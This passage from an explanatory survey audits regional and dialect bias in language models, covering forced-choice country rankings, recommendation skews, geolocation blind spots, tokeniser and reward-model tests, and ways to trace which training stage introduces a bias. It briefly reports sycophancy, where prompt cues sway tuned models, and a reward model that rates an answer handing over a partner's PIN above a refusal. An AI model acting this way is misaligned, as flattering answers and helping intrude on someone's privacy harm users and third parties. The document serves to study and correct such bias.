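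GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of intelligence resembled Model B's. The printed ratings hardly varied, and their correlation with infant survival was only 0.22. When Manvi and colleagues calculated more precise ratings from the probabilities of the possible answers, the correlation rose to 0.59, although the ratings still differed from their average by only 0.07 points.

The models also rated each location on control topics that should not depend on place, such as residents' body temperature. They showed little agreement on these, so they were not simply giving some regions low numbers for everything. A small test with GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT also suggested regional bias. Asked to choose between Africa and Europe, it chose Africa all 30 times for users who wanted wildlife, deserts or a safari, but in none of 50 requests to meet people who were likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working.

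*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rating test, with the same 2,000 locations, on six current "decision models", including a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and companies use such models to grade and sort things cheaply. All six rated people in poorer places lower on all five traits. The researchers also tested the language models that some of the six were built from, and concluded that most of the bias came from those language models.

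The agreement between six models is good evidence about the direction of the differences. As with Model B, the differences could still be small, but small differences matter more in a decision model than in a chatbot, because software that sorts applicants by score will rank one person above another over a hundredth of a point.

### *The silicon gaze* and its 20.3 million questions

The largest study of such judgements, *The silicon gaze* (2026), uses comparisons instead of ratings. Between March and May 2025, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The instructions included "You have to pick one" and limited the reply to a name.

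The researchers compared places on 311 questions, including who is smarter, who is smellier and where the bread is better. They covered 197 countries, as well as states, cities or neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States. They asked about every pair in both orders, so comparing all the countries on one question took 38,612 queries (197 × 196). The country comparisons alone took about 12 million queries.

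Each pair of answers produces a score:

| Answer when Germany comes first | Answer when Brazil comes first | Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | +1 | −1 |
| Brazil | Brazil | −1 | +1 |
| Germany | Brazil | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | Germany | 0 | 0 |

A country's total can therefore range from −196 to +196. Asking in both orders is sensible because, for some questions in early tests, the model always picked the first country named.

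About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as those about stupidity, ugliness or laziness, and least common for questions about safety, political stability or work–life balance. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the model more careful about insulting individuals than about judging whole societies. But ties can also come from order effects, since a model that always picks the first name will tie on every pair when each is asked in both orders. Auditors should count refusals and order effects separately. A country with 98 wins and 98 losses also gets the same total as one that ties with everybody.

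The model gave the same answer to a repeated question 97% of the time, but even a mild preference could produce that consistency at the temperature the researchers used. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and they set it to 0.1, which raises the odds between two possible answers to the tenth power. A preference of 60 to 40 becomes about 98 to 2, and two runs then agree 97% of the time. The rankings are therefore much better evidence of which answer the model favors than of how strongly it favors it.

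The choices also do not form a consistent ranking. The model might pick A over B and B over C, but then C over A, so the researchers could not save money by skipping pairs.

On the question of where people are smarter, the model put all the high-income countries in the top category. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries it placed above the middle, and Chad came last. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the neighbourhoods it ranked highest for beautiful people tended to be richer or have more White residents.

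The University of Oxford's January 2026 announcement, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, describes a systematic preference for wealthier, Western regions. The maps fit that description, but Kerche and colleagues read them by eye and left comparisons with other statistics for later papers. A rank correlation with income for each of the 311 questions would show how general the pattern is. "Amplifies" is also stronger than the data supports, because showing amplification would require comparing the answers with the training text, which OpenAI has not published.

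### Five kinds of bias

Kerche and colleagues sort the causes of these rankings into five types:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The training text contains little about a place | Much of sub-Saharan Africa ranks low for bread, although it has breads such as *kisra* |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Chad ranks last for smart people |
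| Averaging | Many different sources shrink to one simple image | Iran ranks first for poetry, perhaps because of the fame of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | The model repeats a cliché | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes", perhaps because travel writers love its slogan *pura vida* |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a vaguer quality | The United States and Israel rank high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because they have many funded start-ups |

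The researchers acknowledge that these are interpretations of maps. They did not test any of the five causes, and the types of bias overlap. For example, their definition of trope bias mentions beautiful Persian poetry, but Iran's rank for poetry is their main example of averaging. Chad's position could come from a lack of text, insulting text, a cliché about Africa, or published test scores that stand in for intelligence.

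Pairs of opposite questions could separate some of these causes. If the model has little information about Chad and tends to pick familiar names, it should rarely pick Chad as either "smarter" or "more ignorant". If the training text portrays Chad badly, the model should rarely pick it as "smarter" but often as "more ignorant". Kerche and colleagues report that neighbourhood rankings for "more ugly", "more ignorant" and "smellier" were consistent with those for beauty. For neighbourhoods, the model's choices seem to reflect an evaluation of the places and not just their familiarity.

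Testing the other explanations requires more data. For proxy bias, an auditor could check whether the ranking for entrepreneurial spirit follows venture funding more closely than it follows income. For pattern bias, they could count how often words such as "smart" appear near each country's name in the model's training text, but only if that text is public.

### What forced choices leave out

GPT-4o-mini had to name a winner even when a sensible answer would have been that the question is silly. Multiple-choice political tests force a choice in the same way. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in its normal interface which country is best, it explained several criteria and gave a list. The countries listed were all wealthy and mostly Western, so the lean remained, but one question can't show whether it would on the other topics.

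Some of the questions also have partly factual answers. A country at war should rank low for safety, and an auditor would need crime and conflict statistics to tell whether it ranks too low. There is no similar standard for checking a ranking of "smellier people." The authors caution against treating any of the rankings as correct or incorrect, which is reasonable for smell but gives up useful information about safety.

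All the questions were in English, so the rankings may differ in other languages. They may also depend on the model. The researchers report checking the results against the larger GPT-4o on only one question, about which countries are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people, and 3% of the choices differed.

Models from different companies vary much more. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 forced-choice questions and scored how readily each one favoured a region. Scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models with high scores kept choosing a region even when the prompt stated that the options were equivalent. Such prompts are worth adding to a forced-choice audit because any consistent preference in the answers is clearly unjustified.

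### Which countries and brands a model recommends

A user who asks for suggestions usually sees only a handful of names, so being left out may harm a place more than a slightly lower rating. Manvi and colleagues tested for such omissions by collecting 50 lists of countries from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, using five requests. One was for somewhere with warm and empathetic neighbours, and another was for somewhere to find a loving spouse. The countries it named had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, while those it left out had a median of 14.

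Three of the five requests came from someone deciding where to live, and good health care is reasonable to consider even if the user doesn't mention it. That could explain some of the difference, but it is a poor explanation for the spouse.

In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi found disparities between countries in both travel recommendations and stories set in particular places. Stories are worth testing separately because a model can mention a country often and still generate little detail about it.

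In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) examined which brands and destinations models recommend to shoppers and travellers. They generated 2,070 questions as if from different kinds of customers, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now outdated, these questions and extracted the first five recommendations from each answer. GPT-4o included Tesla in 92% of its answers about electric cars and Samsung in 97% of those about smartphones, whatever the customer's priorities.

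To compare two regions, they used the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers of recommendations:

$$L = \log\frac{n_{\text{US}} + 0.5}{n_{\text{Europe}} + 0.5}$$

They calculated this for each kind of customer and took the average. The added 0.5 avoids division by zero. A result of 0 means equal numbers from both regions, and raising *e* to the power of *L* converts the result back into a ratio. For universities, GPT-4o's average was 2.15, which means the model named American universities about nine times as often as European ones. The top ten of the 2025 QS world ranking contained five European universities and four American ones.

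The ratio means little without a reference of this kind. GPT-4o recommended American laptop brands more than 140 times as often as European ones, but Europe has few large laptop makers. It recommended American brands only about twice as often as Asian ones.

The results for weekend trips show a different problem. All of Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions were American cities, as were nine of GPT-4o's, while DeepSeek leaned towards Europe and suggested Paris most often. Rienecker and colleagues contrast the American suggestions with the ten cities that receive the most international visitors, eight in Asia and two in Europe, but this comparison is weak because most people spend a weekend near home. It is more telling that the researchers were in Sweden and wrote in English without mentioning where they were. Gemini most often suggested Asheville, North Carolina, which makes sense only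 if the user is American. Repeating the questions with the user's home city included would show whether the models wrongly guess where the user lives or tend to suggest American cities regardless.

Before comparing regions, the researchers removed any brand or place that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers on its topic. In the eight topics they sorted by region, none of the remaining brands or places were from Africa or South America.

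### Photo location and blind spots inside countries

A country can appear often in a model's answers while most of its cities never do. Photo-location tests make this easy to measure, because the auditor knows where each picture was taken and can choose how many to include from each city.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, showed four models street photographs from six countries, using ten cities per country and ten pictures per city, and collected three answers for each picture. For the Nigerian pictures, GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 131 times out of 300. Only 30 of the 300 answers were for pictures of Lagos, so at least 101 of the 131 were wrong. GPT-4o never named Nnewi or Uyo, a state capital. Gemini 1.5 Pro placed 60% of the Brazilian pictures in São Paulo.

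If a model recognises a Nigerian street but can't tell which city it is in, Lagos is the best single guess because it is the largest city. But guesses that are reasonable for each picture can leave whole cities out of the full set of answers. The same effect occurred with the photograph labels that identified most cooks as women.

Concentration can be summarised with Shannon entropy, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that name city *i*:

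$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives the effective number of cities, which is how many cities would produce the same entropy if the model named them equally often. If a model names ten cities equally often, *H* is 3.32 and the effective number is 10. If it names one city 91% of the time and nine others 1% each, *H* is 0.72 and the effective number is 1.6, even though all ten cities appear.

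*AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) applied this measure to ten models' guesses about where 1,080 street views of South Korea were taken. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entropy of 5.06 corresponds to about 33 cities, and Qwen2-VL's 1.91 to about four. HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, had an entropy corresponding to about five cities, so a model from a local developer doesn't necessarily have a more detailed picture of the country. The models often mistook middle-sized cities for Seoul.

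An entropy score also needs to be compared with the entropy of the correct answers. A quarter of these photographs show Seoul, so even perfect answers would be somewhat concentrated.

Models placed 37% of urban scenes within 20 kilometres of the right spot, but only 14% of rural ones. Part of that gap must come from the pictures, because fields contain fewer signs than shopping streets. Wang and colleagues could measure how much by asking Koreans to locate the same photographs.

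Worldwide, a city's size seems to matter more for accuracy than its wealth. In a second set of pictures from 60 large cities, the four models in Huang and colleagues' test named the right city 52% of the time when it had more than 10 million people and 39% when it had fewer. They were right 49% of the time for cities with many millionaires and 42% for other cities, though Gemini did about equally well on both.

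Wongso and colleagues found that, on a collection of everyday photographs, openly available decision models recognised the subject more often than models trained for that task, but made mistakes that were more clustered in particular areas. To measure this clustering, they shuffled the right and wrong results among the locations, measured the clustering again and subtracted the shuffled value from the original. Without this correction, a model that is wrong almost everywhere looks geographically biased regardless of where its errors fall.

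Tests of written knowledge rarely go below the national level. *LocalBench*, by Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, tests models' knowledge of counties, including topics such as local government and neighbourhood culture. A chatbot's knowledge of national statistics doesn't help someone who asks it how a town council works.

### Whether regional bias can be corrected

Kerche and colleagues argue that these biases are built into generative AI rather than an error that developers can fix. Models learn from written records, and for centuries a few rich countries produced most of those records and decided what went into them. The researchers still recommend remedies, such as publishing refusal rates by region and paying communities to digitise local archives, which they expect to reduce the harm but not remove its cause.

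That view looks too pessimistic about facts. Web search nearly closed the income gap for one model in 2024, and supplying a page greatly raised the scores in *ListQA*. But as Kerche and colleagues point out, search can only find what somebody has recorded and put online. It will help more with questions about a country's unemployment rate than with questions about a village's history.

The evidence on judgements is mixed. Among the five models Manvi and colleagues tested, Gemini Pro's bias score was about six times that of Llama 2 70B, the least biased, so developers' choices may make a large difference even when they all train on much the same web data. But every model in both rating studies showed the bias, and GPT-4 Turbo's answer probabilities correlated with infant survival even where its printed ratings barely did.

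More data would not help a model answer a question such as which country has smarter people, because the question has no right answer. A model can decline to answer, as GPT-4o-mini sometimes did despite its instructions. Refusing protects the user who asks directly, but it doesn't show that the model no longer associates intelligence with certain countries. To check, an auditor has to test tasks the model has no reason to refuse, such as ranking job applications that differ only in the applicant's home town.

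## Finding the stage of training at which a bias enters

An auditor who finds that a model gives worse answers in AAE still doesn't know what the developer should fix. The developer needs different web pages if the training data lacks AAE text, but more web pages won't help if the bias comes from the ratings. Measuring the bias at every stage isn't enough to locate the source, because a later stage can inherit a bias from an earlier one. The auditor has to change one stage, keep the others the same, and see whether the bias changes too.

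### Five comparisons

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence about causes to the strongest.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model and its tuned version | Whether the bias appears or grows after pretraining | Whether tuning supplied the bias or brought out something already there |
| Same model, different tokeniser | Whether the bias depends on how the text is split when the model reads it | How the original tokeniser affected what the model learned |
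| Reward model scored on matched pairs | Whether its scores depend on dialect | Where the reward model got this, and whether the finished model is affected |
| Different base models, same preference data | Whether the bias comes with the base model | Which part of the base model's training caused it |
| Retraining on altered data | Whether that data contributes to the bias | Whether the result holds for much larger models |

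### Before and after tuning

Comparing a pretrained model with its tuned version is easy because several developers release both. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) makes this comparison for sycophancy and similar biases, in which a cue in the prompt changes the model's answer. Four of the five pretrained models changed their answers only 0.2–4% as often as their tuned versions did.

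This suggests that tuning matters a great deal for such biases. But pretrained models are also worse at following instructions, so they may respond less to anything in a prompt. A "pretrained" model may also still be influenced by post-training. According to the same paper, Alibaba used earlier tuned models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it.

A bias that appears only after tuning may still depend on the pretrained model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured the tendency to judge a logical argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on a scale from −1 to 1. After tuning, OLMo's score on one version of the test fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while the score for Google's T5 rose from −0.03 to 0.50. The two models had learned from different sets of example answers, so an auditor who saw only these scores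 would probably attribute the difference to the examples.

Itzhak and colleagues then tuned each model on the other's examples. Most versions of OLMo still had negative scores, and most versions of T5 still had positive ones. The direction of the bias therefore came mainly from the pretrained model, although the bias had hardly shown before tuning.

### How tokenisers split dialect

A tokeniser might keep "doing" as one token but split "doin" into "do" and "in". The model then has to infer from two common pieces that the word is a form of "doing". This splitting is a plausible cause of dialect gaps and is easy to measure.

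In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) counted tokens in paired AAE and SAE tweets with seven tokenisers. The AAE versions needed more tokens per word with every tokeniser, but on average only seven more per hundred words. Elle also converted SAE texts into five dialects with Multi-VALUE, which applies grammar rules. The Appalachian, African American and Chicano versions needed more tokens than the originals, while the Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer. Elle points out that the dialects' order by token count loosely parallels their speakers' incomes in the United States, but with only five dialects this could easily be a coincidence.

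The number of tokens is also a poor guide to how hard a dialect is for a model to predict. Singaporean English needed the fewest tokens but was the hardest of the five, with each token typically about 4.9 times less probable than in SAE. Chicano English needed more tokens than SAE, but each was typically only 1.5 times less probable.

To test the tokeniser's effect directly, Elle gave nine tuned models ReDial's reasoning tasks split into single characters. If the splitting of dialect words caused the accuracy gap, this should have closed it, because both versions of each task were now split the same way. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce. A simple classifier could also still identify the dialect from a model's internal activity at least 86% of the time. This result is less informative, because the texts do differ and a model could encode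 the dialect while understanding both versions perfectly.

The test rules out the possibility that the gap arises only when the model reads the question. The tokeniser could still contribute to the gap, because the models had learned from ordinary tokens. If "doin" was always split into two pieces during training, the model may have learned less about it, and spelling it out afterwards won't correct that.

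A stronger test is to train a new model with each tokeniser. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) did this in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, using small models of 110 million parameters, all trained on the same text. They tested the models on sentiment, paraphrase and inference tasks in standard English and in five dialect versions generated with Multi-VALUE. The gaps below come from the models' average scores.

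| Tokeniser | Standard | Dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Wikipedia | 80.7 | 79.3 | 1.4 |
| Built from tweets | 81.1 | 78.7 | 2.4 |
| Built from biomedical abstracts | 80.8 | 78.6 | 2.2 |
| Vocabulary of 4,000 tokens | 80.1 | 78.2 | 1.9 |
| Vocabulary of 128,000 tokens | 81.4 | 79.6 | 1.8 |
| No initial splitting into words | 73.4 | 69.8 | 3.6 |

The gap is about 2 points with every tokeniser except the one in the last row, where the model did badly at everything. Even a tokeniser built from tweets, which contain many informal spellings, didn't reduce it. Differences of a point could be chance, since Wegmann and colleagues trained only one model per tokeniser. Multi-VALUE mostly changes grammar, so the test contains few of the spellings that tokenisers break up. For dialect grammar, at least, a better tokeniser is unlikely to close the gap.

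Nayeem and Rafiei used British and American English to separate the tokeniser's effect from the model's in another way. Tokenisers generally represent American forms with fewer tokens, so the researchers also compared sentences in which both forms took the same number. All ten models they tested still predicted the British form less accurately, and that difference must come from something the models had learned.

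One study's counts of British and American variants in training data suggest why models might favor American forms, but don't settle at which stage the models learned to do so. American forms made up 76% of the variants in 21 public post-training datasets, and 81% in those for preferences, reward models and safety. They were also more common in the six pretraining collections, so only retraining could show how much each kind of data contributes to the bias.

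### Why AAE costs more to predict

The pretraining penalty, −log *p*, is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 20%, the penalty is 1.61 nats. If it gave 11.4%, the penalty is 2.17 nats, or 0.56 more.

Elle found that the loss per token of nine pretrained models was on average 0.56 nats higher on the AAE versions of the ReDial tasks than on the SAE versions. Since *e* to the power of 0.56 is 1.75, the models typically gave the actual next token a probability 1.75 times lower in AAE. The gap was between 0.47 and 0.66 nats in every model, from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

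Penalties per token can mislead when a tokeniser splits the texts being compared differently. In Elle's results, Khmer translations of the ReDial tasks were much easier for the models to predict per token than the English originals, though the models had surely learned far less Khmer. This is likely because tokenisers break Khmer words into many small pieces, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict. The problem is probably minor for AAE, because the difference in tokens per word is small and extra splitting would tend to make AAE look easier to predict.

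The scarcity of AAE in web collections could explain the gap, but some of the gap may instead come from the casual phrasing of ReDial's AAE versions, since casual phrasing would be harder to predict in any dialect.

### What the gradients show

Elle also examined how the models would learn from each text. After a model reads a text, training calculates how to change each weight to reduce the penalty. The full list of these changes, with a direction and a size for each weight, is based on the gradient. Two texts with similar gradients would push the model in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

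$$\text{similarity} = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\,\lVert g_2 \rVert}$$

In a model with three weights, gradients of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) have a similarity of 1, because they differ only in size. Gradients of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) have a similarity of 0, because the texts affect different weights.

One might expect the AAE and SAE versions of a question to have more similar gradients than two unrelated questions. Elle found the opposite. Matched versions had an average similarity of 0.35, while unrelated questions in SAE had 0.57. Elle expresses the difference as a *z*-score, the distance from the unrelated pairs' average in standard deviations:

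$$z = \frac{\mu_{\text{matched}} - \mu_{\text{unrelated}}}{\sigma_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

The average was −2.64. (The rounded averages and the overall standard deviation of 0.10 would give −2.2, presumably because Elle calculated *z* separately for each model and task and then averaged.)

Elle concludes that models find AAE content harder to learn from than unrelated SAE content. But the comparison changes two things at once:

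| Pair | Same dialect | Same question | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SAE questions | Yes | No | 0.57 |
| SAE and AAE versions of one question | No | Yes | 0.35 |
| An SAE question and an unrelated AAE question | No | No | Not compared |

The missing row would show whether shared meaning raises the similarity. If that row's similarity were 0.15, sharing a question would add 0.20, and the model would be detecting much of the common content despite the dialect. If it were 0.35, sharing a question would add nothing.

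Shared surface form probably explains much of the result. Elle also made copies of the SAE questions with 5% of the characters replaced at random, and these had a similarity of only 0.50 to the originals, below the 0.57 for unrelated questions. Dropping 15% of the characters gave a *z* of −2.58, almost the same as AAE, and alternating capital letters gave −3.36. The unrelated questions may score high because they come from the same few tests and share a format and stock phrases. Unusual spellings also carry large penalties, so they can dominate a text's gradient.

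Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* and applied it to 1,000 educational web pages. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation, or of a page and a copy with altered capitals, were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages. The gradients mostly reflected language and spelling. In more capable models, the gradients of altered copies were consistently more similar to those of the originals than the gradients of unrelated pages were. Negative *z* scores are therefore known to occur in weaker models with many kinds of altered text, not only dialect. Elle's largest models still had negative scores for AAE, perhaps because of the shared format or because 12 billion parameters isn't enough.

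A text can produce a different gradient without being hard to learn from. Kazdan and colleagues are concerned with texts whose gradients are too similar, because a model gains little from a second text that changes it in the same way as the first. By that reasoning, a model that has already learned the SAE version of a text may gain more from the AAE version if their gradients differ.

### Whether prediction loss explains wrong answers

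The tuned models' accuracy on ReDial was 3.09 points lower in AAE than in SAE, though the gap varied by model. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.1% in SAE to 88.0% in AAE for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 55.9% to 50.2% for Llama 3 8B, and from 81.1% to 79.6% for Qwen 3 8B. These gaps are smaller than the 6.8-point average in the original ReDial study, but Elle also corrected errors in the questions and changed their format, so improvements in newer models may explain only part of the difference.

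AAE is rare in the training text and models predict it badly, but Elle's tests with damaged text indicate that something other than general difficulty in predicting the text makes models answer AAE questions wrongly. SAE with 15% of its characters missing was harder to predict than AAE, yet none of the damaged or translated versions reduced accuracy by more than 1.23 points. Models may misread particular AAE constructions, or some of the rewritten questions may be less precise than the originals.

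Elle found differences at every stage and concludes that every stage introduces the "dialect tax." The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. As Elle acknowledges, the study involved no model training and can't identify when a difference becomes encoded, so the later differences could all result from the earliest one.

### Testing reward models with dialect

Reward models are easier to test than raters because an auditor can give them any pair of texts. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into African American English with software that changes the grammar first and then the spelling.

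All 17 models chose the better answer less often in AAE, by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in SAE but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in AAE. Both answers are in the same dialect, so the test doesn't depend on whether a model generally scores AAE higher or lower. However, it assumes that the conversion never changes which answer is better.

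Mire and colleagues tested whether the models prefer one dialect by comparing scores for the same text in SAE and AAE. They used the converted answers and a second set of 2,365 human-written pairs, most of which were the tweets and translations that Hofmann's and Kondapally's teams also used. A positive Cohen's *d* means a preference for SAE.

| | Software-converted answers | Human-written pairs |
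|---|---|---|
| Range of *d* | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Models significantly preferring SAE | 17 | 6 |
| Models significantly preferring AAE | 0 | 9 |
| No significant preference | 0 | 2 |

An auditor would report a strong and universal bias against AAE using only the software's pairs, but no consistent bias using only the human-written ones. The human-written texts had no prompts, which is an unnatural input for a reward model. The software's output can be awkward, and linguistics students who spoke AAE had earlier rated its spelling changes only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

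The direction of translation may also have affected the results. In the converted set, the AAE text was reworked from SAE, while in most of the human-written pairs the SAE text was reworked from AAE. If reward models tend to prefer original text to reworked text, that would push the results in the directions the study found. Having AAE speakers write answers to the same prompts in both dialects would remove this difference.

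Elle later tested ten reward models on the ReDial tasks and also found no consistent preference. The average score with SAE was 0.43 points higher for programming, but 0.08 points lower for logic and 0.14 points lower for planning. The difference for arithmetic was not significant. All these effects were small (*d* ≤ 0.25).

However, Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Training never uses a reward model to choose between two questions. Suppose it scores two answers at 3.4 and 2.4 when the question is in SAE, and at 3.0 and 2.0 when it is in AAE. Elle's measure shows a preference of 0.4 for SAE, but the better answer scores one point higher in both dialects. Any amount added equally to the scores of all answers to a question cancels out in the formula for the tuned model, so this preference would not affect what the model learns to say.

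In a test more relevant to training, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt in AAE and compared AAE answers with SAE answers. All 17 models scored the SAE answers higher, with effects between 0.34 and 0.85. Training with such a reward would push a model to reply in SAE, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. But the test used only converted text, so it needs repeating with answers that people wrote.

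The two studies show that reward models respond to dialect even when the meaning stays the same. The models' preference between dialects changes with the source of the text and the task, so the studies don't show a general preference against AAE. The drop in accuracy is more consistent evidence of a problem. Neither study shows whether the raters, the choice of answers they saw, or the underlying language model is responsible.

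### Same preference data, different base model

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to give scores, so the reward model may keep some of the original model's leanings regardless of what the raters preferred. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

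The researchers gave the models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. They then used psychologists' word lists to compare the scores of agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of communion words, such as "love" and "family".

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, with *d* between 0.40 and 0.43. It reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so the models' preference for certain words depended on the question. The Llama models favoured agency words only relative to the Gemma models. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma models.

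The same difference between Llama and Gemma appeared in the probabilities that both their pretrained and tuned versions assigned to these words. This suggests that the difference comes from the base models, but it could also have arisen because developers used different preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings, and the difference remained.

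They also varied the amount of data from about 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training. Runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely close it. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference.

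That number isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a technique designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

This is better evidence of a cause than a before-and-after comparison, because only the base model changed. But Llama and Gemma differ in size, design and tokeniser as well as in training text. Christian and colleagues also started from the tuned versions, so earlier post-training could have contributed to the difference. The pretrained versions show a matching pattern, though, so much of the difference was probably there before any tuning.

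Itzhak and colleagues found similar evidence for a wider range of biases by swapping the example answers used to tune models. They scored each model on 32 biases in judgement, including stereotyping, and tested whether the results grouped better by pretrained model or by tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. The pretrained model mattered more, but 0.104 is a weak grouping. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

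A base model's leanings can therefore affect a finished assistant twice, because developers start from a language model when they build the assistant and again when they build the reward model that scores it. Hiring different raters would correct only part of this, especially if the developer collects few comparisons. The starting model also seems to affect dialect preferences, though this is less certain because the evidence comes from only one pair of models. Elle found that one reward model built on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored SAE questions 0.41 points higher, while one from the same developer built on the tuned version scored them 0.19 points lower.

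### Retraining on altered data

The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in the data suspected of causing the bias. Itzhak and colleagues say that pretraining models from scratch would have strengthened their conclusions but was too expensive. Training a reward model costs much less, and Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this test on one. They added training examples that marked the answer with more jargon as the worse one, which brought the model's choices closer to people's.

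For dialect, a researcher could train models on web text with and without a filter that removes many AAE pages, and then tune each version on two sets of preference data. The invented results below show the gap in accuracy between SAE and AAE, in percentage points:

| | Usual raters | Raters who speak AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text | 6 | 5 |
| Text with AAE pages restored | 3 | 2 |

In this example, restoring the pages reduces the gap by 3 points with either group of raters, and changing the raters reduces it by 1 point whether or not the pages are restored, so the developer should start with the filter. If the gap closed only when the developer made both changes, neither stage alone would be the cause.

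Each version needs several training runs, because results also vary with the random order of the data and other random settings. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the same tuning with three random seeds, some biases were near zero in one run and much larger in another. If the gap in the example typically varied by 2 points between runs, a single run of each version could not show that the raters made any difference.

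The researcher also has to keep the total amount of text equal and match the restored pages to the others by topic. Otherwise, a model might improve because it was trained on more song lyrics or casual conversation. Using small models reduces the computing time, and Wegmann and colleagues needed less than 15 hours on a graphics processor for each of theirs. But Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest that small models learn more from spelling and less from meaning than large ones do, so an experiment with small models could exaggerate how much a large model depends on having AAE in its training data.
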